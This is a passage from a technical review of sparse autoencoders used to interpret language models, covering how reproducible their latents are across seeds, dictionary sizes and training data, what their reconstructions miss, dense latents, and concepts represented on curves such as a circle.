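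In this test, two SAEs may agree because they share a bias. For example, Balagansky and colleagues matched SAE latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection used for that work had started from the same seed, which probably made the match look better. Two SAEs can also disagree when both are right, if each has room for only some of the model's features and they learn different ones.

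### What counts as a match

The latents in an SAE have no fixed order, so researchers have to pair up the latents of two dictionaries before comparing them. They can use nearest-neighbour matching or the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues found that both methods identify nearly the same latents as matched.

Most studies count two latents as the same if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Matches this close almost never happen by chance. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others has a similarity of only about 0.14. But the threshold is lenient enough to match latents for different concepts. A "blue square" latent that points midway between perpendicular "blue" and "square" directions has a similarity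 of 0.707 with each, so it would count as a match for either. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule, under which the encoder directions must also match and must give the same pairing as the decoder directions.

### Changing the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, changing only the seed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%.

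They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in another run, only about 1% of an SAE's latents would be missing from all eight others. The actual figure was about 35%. So some features are easier for SAEs to find than others, and their latents reappear in many more runs.

A latent that appears in only one SAE can still be easy to describe. One such latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting which texts activate it, yet its similarity to its matched latent in the other SAE was only 0.10. On average, though, latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions.

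Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on a middle layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. Roughly half of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

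The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor" or "wr", while stable latents more often responded to phrases such as "no longer" or to groups of related words. Using only their descriptions, GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy.

To compare how much stable and unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set some latents to zero and replaced GPT-2's activation with the SAE's reconstruction. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are less active. Removing many unstable latents reduced the explained variance only slightly and made GPT-2's predictions only modestly worse. Removing far fewer stable latents had a larger effect.

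The directions of unstable latents are not random. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that these latents effectively occupy about 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. The main directions of the unstable group in one SAE were also a good approximation of the unstable groups in the others.

This overlap is less striking than the phrase "reproducible subspace" suggests, because a random direction already has about 65% of its squared length in any 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space. Their more convincing test was to train a simple classifier to identify one SAE's unstable latents from their decoder directions. It worked almost equally well on another SAE, with an F1 of about 0.7, where guessing would give about 0.2 at most. Unstable latents therefore seem to come from the same region of activation space in every run, but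 each run divides that region differently.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial features. They placed 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found the plane. In a plane, many sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations, as in the earlier example of four features and their diagonals. A concept that occupies a plane or a curve could have the same effect. The experiment shows that crowding features into few dimensions is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2.

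When SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, even though automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. The training recipe alone therefore does not explain why SAEs trained on the normal GPT-2 agree. Their stable latents must reflect some structure that GPT-2 acquired in training, though that structure could be a pattern in the activations that later layers do not use.

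In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to predict from one SAE which latents would reappear under a different seed. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. Firing frequency scored 0.61. The best single predictor, at 0.82, was the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

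Lim and colleagues had expected latents in crowded regions to be less reproducible, since crowding seems to leave more freedom to choose directions. They checked that crowded latents were not simply matching any nearby direction. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best candidates had a correlation of at most 0.03. They suggest that important concepts attract many latents in every run. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat high similarity between latents as a sign that the latents mix features, so some of the most reproducible latents may instead be mixtures that every seed learns.

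### Changing the size

Larger SAEs often replace a general latent with several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. In one SAE, Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fires on base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Larger SAEs can also have latents with no counterpart in smaller ones, such as latents for individual chemical elements in an SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

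Leask and colleagues separate these two cases with a method they call stitching. They add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one, without retraining, and measure the reconstruction error. The error falls if the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and rises if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because the reconstruction then counts it twice. For example, if an activation contains a direction at strength 1 and two latents each add it at strength 1, the reconstruction is too large by 1 in that direction.

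"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares L1 SAEs trained on GPT-2 with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. In the two smallest, with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger SAE had no match in the smaller one with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE usually reduced its reconstruction error, and adding all of them reduced it by almost 10%. One of the unmatched latents fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3.

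Stitching shows that the smaller SAEs are incomplete. This is not very surprising for dictionaries of this size, and there might still be a complete set of features that only a much larger SAE could find. The latents in the larger SAE that did have matches are a greater challenge to the idea of canonical units. Some of them resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents.

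Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents for the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, allowing an average of four meta-latents per direction. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

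These decompositions hold beyond a few chosen examples. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the latents' directions, whereas four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain roughly 5% of a random direction in 768 dimensions. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size.

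But the remaining 45% matters too. GPT-2 could have a separate direction for Einstein that lies close to its directions for scientists and Germans because the three often call for similar predictions. A meta-SAE would decompose that direction just as it would a true combination. The result shows that the large SAE's latents overlap systematically and meaningfully, but only an experiment on GPT-2 could show whether the model treats Einstein as a single concept.

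Peng and colleagues were more optimistic about size. Their atomic theory predicts that frequent features in a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones. They tested this on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger SAEs.

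Peng and colleagues also allowed the larger SAEs more active latents, raising L0 from 32 to 128. When they raised the 4,096-latent SAEs to an L0 of 128 as well, the shares fell to 59% and 64%. Their choice of L0 therefore made the persistence look somewhat stronger but doesn't fully explain it.

Peng and colleagues also found cases in the Gemini model where a general latent lost through splitting seemed to return in a larger SAE, as their theory predicts. The table shows how often the main latent for "starts with a" fired on words with each of four beginnings.

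| Latents in the SAE | L0 | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, the SAE has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of their directions contains some of the "a" direction, so the general latent is rarely needed on those words. The largest SAE has both the general latent and the specific ones.

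However, L0 increases with dictionary size in this table. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs an L0 of 128 too, the general latents no longer disappeared and returned. They concede that splitting may mainly result from too low an L0. This undermines the most distinctive evidence for their theory, which was that general latents disappear and then return. It also supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that an SAE with too few active latents mixes features.

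### Changing the data

Changing the training text is a harder test than changing the seed, because the best dictionary for one set of texts may not be the best for another. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections, for example one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of the PCA directions matched, and the median was 1%.

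Similarity between the collections therefore does not fully explain the agreement between SAEs. More frequent latents were also more likely to match, as the recovery principle predicts. But PCA is a fairly weak baseline. When two directions have nearly the same variance, a small change in the data can rotate both, so PCA would be unstable even if the model had no atomic features.

The amount of training text also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%. The SAEs trained on less text already had reconstruction close to that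 of the 500-million-token SAE, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents have stabilized.

Some of this agreement may come from shared starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, both features have the same position in their dictionaries, such as number 2,782. This would be extremely unlikely if the two SAEs had started from different random weights.

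Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it converge to the same directions as the data grow. The proof assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss and that only one dictionary achieves it. Either assumption could fail in practice. Paulo and Belrose blame a failure of the first, because the SAE loss has many local minima where training can get stuck. The second fails for the plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial test, where more than one dictionary achieves the lowest loss.

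### Reconciling the results

The table lists the main figures. All of them use the 0.7 threshold, but only Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to match.

| Study | Activations | Latents | What changed | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP block | 131,072 | Seed | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP block | 32,768 | Seed | 42% |
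| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Seed | 75% on average |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | Several sizes, L1 penalty | New SAE of the same size | 94% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | Seed | 87% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | Seed | 54% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | Size, all larger SAEs | 73% |
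| Peng and colleagues | Text embeddings, both models | 16,384 | Dataset | 26–59% |

Dictionary size explains part of the spread. Paulo and Belrose find that the share of matching latents falls as SAEs grow, and conclude that larger SAEs seem to diverge. The number of matching latents can still rise. In the seed test by Peng and colleagues, 470 of 512 latents matched (92%), then 3,564 of 4,096 (87%) and 17,856 of 32,768 (54%). Both trends would be expected if every run finds the frequent features and fills its remaining latents with different rare ones.

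The trend does not always hold, however. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 as dictionaries grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, but rose from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M.

Peng and colleagues used frequency to predict which latents would persist in larger SAEs, with scores of 0.80 to 0.92 for dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents. Lim and colleagues got only 0.61 when they used frequency to predict agreement between seeds, but the two groups measured frequency differently. Peng and colleagues counted only activations stronger than the SAE's median, so their measure combines how often a latent fires with how strongly. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, average strength alone scored 0.78. SAEs therefore seem to reliably find features that are both frequent and strong, which makes sense because missing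 them increases reconstruction error the most.

L0 is harder to choose, because the value that gives the most agreement between seeds is not necessarily the right one. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found that TopK SAEs agree less when more latents can be active. In GPT-2, the stable share fell from 62% at an L0 of 32 to 50% at 80. In Pythia-70M, it fell from 64% at an L0 of 64 to 3% at 256, where most latents had almost stopped firing. But a low L0 causes mixing and splitting. Seeds may still agree when L0 is too low because they all learn the same mixtures, whereas too high an L0 allows each seed to produce a different dictionary.

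This may also explain the Einstein latent, since Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs all had an L0 between 35 and 44, whatever their size. Peng and colleagues would call the Einstein latent a molecule, a mixture of several atoms that a larger SAE with a higher L0 should separate. In their example from the Gemini model, one latent in the 4,096-latent SAE responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The SAE with 131,072 latents has a separate latent for each. The directions for different word beginnings also became almost perpendicular, with the median similarity falling from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the largest.

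On this account, meta-SAEs show that particular latents are not atomic, but atoms may still exist. However, Peng and colleagues treat the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, and an even larger SAE might split those too. Their results also do not show what would happen to Einstein in GPT-2.

The type of activation may be the most important difference. Developers train embedding models so that a simple comparison of two vectors shows how closely two texts are related, which may encourage the tidy sums of directions that SAEs assume. A residual stream also has to carry whatever later layers need to predict the next token. Even within GPT-2, the share of unstable latents in SAEs of 16,384 ranged from 22% in layer 4 to 3% in layer 10. In Gemma-2-2B, the share was at most about 4% in the three layers Gerasimov and colleagues tested. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual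 streams next.

The studies support the view that SAEs trained with different seeds and sizes recover a shared core of latents, while the remaining latents depend on the run. They do not support the view that any one dictionary is the one the model uses. Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition". That description fits the latents outside the core, but it may be too cautious for the core, given how completely the agreement disappeared on a random model.

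### Making SAEs agree

Several groups have tried to make SAEs more consistent. The simplest way is to use an L1 penalty. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of the latents in an L1 SAE were stable and 0.3% were unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for a TopK SAE with about the same L0. As described earlier, the L1 SAE reconstructed activations less accurately. A JumpReLU SAE reconstructed them almost as well as the TopK SAE, with 62% of its latents stable and 3% unstable.

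Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs for vision models in 2025. These restrict the dictionary more directly by tying its directions to typical points in the training data. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations but could not get competitive reconstruction.

The paper's own method pools latents from many SAEs instead. It removes duplicates, keeps the 16,384 latents that reappear most often, and briefly trains the resulting SAE on 2 million tokens. This SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE. On SAEBench it was slightly better at detecting labelled concepts with one latent (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly worse at removing one concept without disturbing others (0.090 against 0.107). During training, some of the latents moved towards directions that reappear less often, so these less stable directions evidently help with reconstruction.

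Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of working latents that met the strict matching rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the latents collapsed to zero. At an L0 of 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly works by making the dictionary smaller, but they did not test this by comparing their SAE with an ordinary one of about 1,700 latents.

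Their unpenalised SAEs were also unusually inconsistent. Fewer than 10% of the latents had a decoder match, whereas Lim and colleagues found 64% stable in the same layer of the same model, using SAEs with half as many latents. Training length could explain some of this gap. Among latents that were clearly stable or unstable, Lim and colleagues found 15% stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. The penalty may therefore add little to a well-trained SAE, even if it looks very effective on a poorly converged one.

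Whether such agreement is evidence of the model's features depends on how the method produces it. Mutual Feature Regularization, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains several SAEs together and rewards them for learning similar latents. Its proponents reason that latents that appear in several runs are more likely to be real. But when the loss rewards agreement, that agreement is much weaker evidence, because the SAEs could lower the loss by converging on the same mixtures. This is less of a problem for pooling, which trains its SAEs separately and makes the selection afterwards. But pooling cannot remove a bias that all the SAEs share, such as an L0 that is too low.

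A method can be perfectly consistent without finding any features. PCA gives the same directions on the same data whatever the seed, and a fixed list of random directions would be the same on any data. The random GPT-2 can be used to check for this. If a method meant to make SAEs consistent also makes them agree on this model, which has learned nothing, the agreement comes from the method.

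## What the reconstruction leaves out

Latents that reappear with every seed may still cover only part of what a model represents. Subtracting an SAE's reconstruction from the activation leaves an error vector, which contains whatever the SAE missed. Researchers measure this error by its size and by how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation, but both measures can make an SAE look better than it is.

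### Explained variance and loss recovered

Explained variance measures the size of the reconstruction error. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports that Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token. Other SAEs score above 99%, but a score that high can be misleading.

In many models, a few tokens have enormous values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. Delisle and Tan show that these massive activations can put almost all the variance along a single direction. If an SAE reconstructs that direction nearly perfectly, then

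unexplained share overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share elsewhere,

where w is the direction's share of the variance. In a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.9989. The SAE missed 33% of the variance in all other directions, but this adds only 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, to the overall figure. The SAE's explained variance is therefore 99.96%.

The model's predictions also depend on the other directions. Delisle and Tan trained new SAEs with the dominant direction removed, then added it back unchanged after reconstruction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the unexplained share of variance in the other directions from 33% to about 22%. By the formula above, total explained variance would rise only from 99.96% to 99.98%. Yet across the models they tested, the new SAEs damaged predictions up to 44% less.

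Many public dictionaries avoid this problem, often because their developers rescaled the activations first. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is typically 2 to 5% larger than the overall share. For Qwen Scope, it is about 99 times the overall share, but the gap almost disappears without the most extreme 0.8% of activations, which its developers also filtered out in training.

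The second measure, loss recovered, looks at predictions. Researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model continue, and record its loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. They compare this with the loss when the activation is set to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model).

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss. This score is measured against zeroing the residual stream, which harms predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. If the normal loss were 2 and zeroing raised it to 12, a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.18. Language models improve slowly with extra training, so a gap of this size can represent a lot of training compute.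 Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Reconstruction error and the damage to the model's predictions often rise and fall together. Gao and colleagues found a regular relationship between the two when they changed only the dictionary size. Comparisons between language models are less reliable. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports that explained variance can rise with model size at a fixed L0 while the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour less well.

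### Comparing SAE errors with random errors

The damage also depends on the direction of the error. One can test this by moving the activation the same distance in a random direction and comparing how much the model's next-token probabilities change. In the first such experiment, on GPT-2 small, SAE errors in the residual stream changed the probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of equal size. This suggested that SAEs systematically lose something GPT-2 uses.

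Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the gap between SAE errors and random errors but questioned the comparison. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, while random errors are equally likely to point in any direction. They therefore generated artificial activations with the same average and pattern of variation as real ones, and used the difference between two of these as the direction of the error. Errors in these directions changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did. The match was close in layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

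SAE errors therefore do not seem unusually harmful compared with other errors along directions in which activations normally vary. They are still more harmful than unstructured noise, so we cannot treat them as harmless.

Some evidence also suggests that a list of active latents misses relationships between them. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tests artificial GPT-2 activations made by adding up SAE latents. A small change to a real activation barely affects GPT-2's output, but the artificial activations lacked this stability, even when their latents had realistic statistics. The paper concludes that real activations are not just "bags of SAE latents".

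### Dark matter

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the error vectors of public SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map with a constant term to predict the error vector from the original activation. They call the part this map predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

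Part of an SAE's reconstruction error can be predicted linearly from the activation because the SAE has no latents for some features. Each missing feature's contribution stays in the error whenever the feature is present, and a linear map can recover most of it if the feature's direction overlaps little with others. Errors that depend on which latents fire are harder to predict this way.

The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors. The size of the error was even easier to predict: a linear readout of the activation explained 70 to 95% of the variance in its squared length. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Shrinkage explains only part of this predictability. If the map were just correcting reconstructions that were too short, the predicted error would point along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the measured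 similarity was about 0.5.

In the middle layers of Gemma 2, linear error fell as dictionaries grew, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as long as L0 did. In other layers, nonlinear error also fell somewhat, though there were too few comparable SAEs to be sure. Engels and colleagues infer that the linear error contains the features a larger SAE would learn. When they extrapolated the trends, some linear error remained at every dictionary size, so not all of it comes from missing latents.

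They then checked whether the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features than the linear part. They trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE, where the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and automatic descriptions of its latents were about 5 percentage points less accurate. These differences support the inference, but they are small. The new SAE still explained about 41% of the nonlinear error, so an SAE can learn some of that part.

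Nonlinear error matters for predictions too. Adding either part back to the reconstruction repaired the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

### Rare concepts

Some missing features can be identified by comparing the SAE's latents with facts the model can reproduce. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the SAE with 34 million latents. To test each borough, they gave Claude a phrase that named it, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had a person judge whether any of those latents' descriptions specifically covered that borough.

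"Scaling Monosemanticity" looked for latents representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. The chance of finding a latent depended closely on how often the concept's name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. It reached 50% at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of working latents, meaning those that ever fire. The largest SAE had 12 million working latents, so a concept needed to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working latents for the same chance.

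A sparse autoencoder can miss a rare concept with almost no effect on its training loss. If the concept appears once in 12 million tokens and accounts for a tenth of the activation's squared length when it does, leaving it out every time adds less than a hundred-millionth of the variance to the reconstruction error. But the autoencoder is then no help to someone who wants to know whether the model is using that concept.

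The information may still be present without a dedicated latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. We therefore can't tell from the missing boroughs alone whether Claude has a feature for each borough that the SAE failed to learn, or represents some boroughs only as combinations of more general features.

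In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that Claude probably has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found. The SAE had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood must contain at least a hundred such places. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* suggested that a full map of the largest models might need billions or trillions of features.

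### What a larger dictionary can and cannot fix

Adding latents to an SAE helps only if the new latents fire. In Anthropic's SAEs, the share of latents that never fired rose from 2% with 1 million latents to 65% with 34 million, so the number that did fire grew only from about 1 million to about 12 million. Gao and colleagues kept that share to 7% in a 16-million-latent SAE by using better starting weights and adding a loss term for inactive latents.

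They also fitted a formula to SAEs trained on GPT-4. With n latents, of which k are active on each token, the unexplained share of the variance is about

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second does not depend on n, so no dictionary size can bring the error below the second term. The table gives the formula's values, although its last rows are for dictionaries far larger than any that Gao and colleagues trained.

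| Latents | Unexplained with 32 active | Unexplained with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| 1 trillion | 22% | 18% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

A trillion latents might cover many more rare concepts and still leave almost a fifth of the variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues suggest that this remaining error could come from unstructured noise or from some other kind of structure in the activations.

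*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why extra latents might not even go to rare concepts. It treats SAE training as dividing latents among features. If every feature is a single direction, the best use of N latents is to give one to each of the N most frequent features, which agrees with the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet and with the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues.

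A feature that occupies a curve or surface can use many latents, each covering a small piece. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the error on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. When β is smaller than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary 100 times larger would cover about 29 times as many features. In one simulation, most of the latents went to a single curved feature, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

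Michaud and colleagues do not claim that curved features take latents away from rare ones in language models, because nobody knows the frequencies or shapes of the real features. When they trained SAEs on artificial curved features that also varied in strength, which may be more realistic, extra latents soon stopped helping. If real features are similar, curved ones would take few latents away from rare ones.

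### Latents that are active all the time

SAEs also have dense latents, usually defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Some fire on half. Since SAEs are supposed to find sparse features, many researchers suspected that dense latents were a training failure. In 2025, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith added a penalty to JumpReLU SAEs to remove them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many dense latents reflect something real. They took activations from a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Dense latents did appear when they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

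Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which together can represent a variable that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. For several groups, Sun and colleagues also found a plausible role:

- Some latents track the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or document. A model always needs this information, for example to predict a full stop.
- Some latents near the output promote words with a particular first letter. Of the 100 tokens that one such latent affects most, 98 start with R, and it fires on 16% of tokens.
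- Some affect how confident the model is. Removing one pair's direction made Gemma's predictions less spread out. The effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the final rescaling step, so Gemma seems to use this direction through that step.

The confidence experiment is the strongest evidence of the three because it links a dense direction to a specific part of Gemma's computation. But Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their retraining experiment shows that the activations contain dense directions, but it doesn't show that each latent matches one variable. If several variables are active on most tokens, an SAE can reconstruct them equally well from many sets of directions.

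The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan studied shows how a real direction can produce arbitrary latents. Each SAE had 38 to 106 latents that helped reconstruct it, and at most 2.6% of these matched a latent in an SAE trained with another seed. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match. Removing a latent can do damage by upsetting a cancellation among the others, so a large effect does not show that GPT-2 uses that latent's direction by itself.

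Penalising dense latents therefore risks hiding variables that the model uses. But keeping them leaves fewer active slots for other latents, since 20 latents that each fire on 30% of tokens take up an average of 6 slots per token. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a separate channel for dense information.

### Separating the causes

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* lists possible reasons for the lost performance: poor training, too few active latents, information that is dense or hard to learn, and wrong assumptions about activations. Changing one part of an SAE at a time can help distinguish such causes.

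Adding latents to the dictionary reduces the linear error and gives rare concepts latents of their own. But the GPT-4 formula has an error floor, and the nonlinear error in Gemma 2 stays steady as the dictionary grows, which indicates that dictionary size is only part of the problem.

To test how much of the error came from weak encoders, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries of several Gemma 2 9B SAEs and replaced the encoders with a search for the best latents, with the same number of latents per token. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and left nonlinear error almost unchanged, so the amortisation gap seems small for these dictionaries. The encoders could still have a larger indirect effect, because the dictionaries learned their directions while paired with them.

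Raising L0, the average number of latents active per token, reduces nonlinear error. In the formula fitted to GPT-4 activations, it also lowers the error that remains however large the dictionary gets. Some of the persistent error therefore comes from allowing too few active latents. This does not identify the correct L0, because lower error need not mean a better dictionary, as the experiments with known features showed.

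The remaining error may come from curved or dense structure that a short sum of directions fits badly, or from noise that the model does not use. Restoring the nonlinear error improves the model's predictions, which is some evidence against pure noise. But restoring any part of the error also brings the activation closer to its original value, which could help even if that part carried no feature. Engels and colleagues found one sign of structure in the error using SAEs on the preceding layer's outputs and on attention and MLP blocks. The reconstructions from each of these SAEs predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so SAEs elsewhere in the model capture at least a little of what one SAE misses.

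## Concepts that are not single directions

Some concepts, such as temperature, hue or the time of day, have values with a natural order. A model might place these values along a curve or surface, called a manifold, instead of giving each one its own direction. The manifold usually lies in a subspace with only a few of the activation's dimensions. If the model computes with positions on the manifold, the feature to look for is the manifold or its subspace, and no single latent can match it. Such curved structure could also explain some of SAEs' reconstruction error.

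### A variable on a circle

Suppose a model represents the time on a 12-hour clock as an angle θ, stored as the point x = (cos θ, sin θ) in a plane. An SAE has N decoder directions of length 1 in this plane, evenly spaced at an angle δ = 360°/N. If x lies at an angle t past direction d₁, on the way to its neighbour d₂, then

x = (sin(δ − t)/sin δ)·d₁ + (sin t/sin δ)·d₂.

If N is at least 3, neither coefficient is negative, so the SAE's directions can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active latents. Each latent is active on the arc between its two neighbours, and together these arcs cover the circle.

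The formula does not depend on where the first direction points. If all times are equally common, rotating the whole set of directions changes neither the error nor the average sparsity penalty, so infinitely many dictionaries are equally good.

Adding latents makes the tiles finer. The table shows this effect for exact reconstruction with two latents and for the best reconstruction with one.

| Latents | Arc each latent covers (two active) | Average L1 cost (two active) | Average squared error (one active) |
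|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 90° | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 30° | 1.006 | 0.006 |

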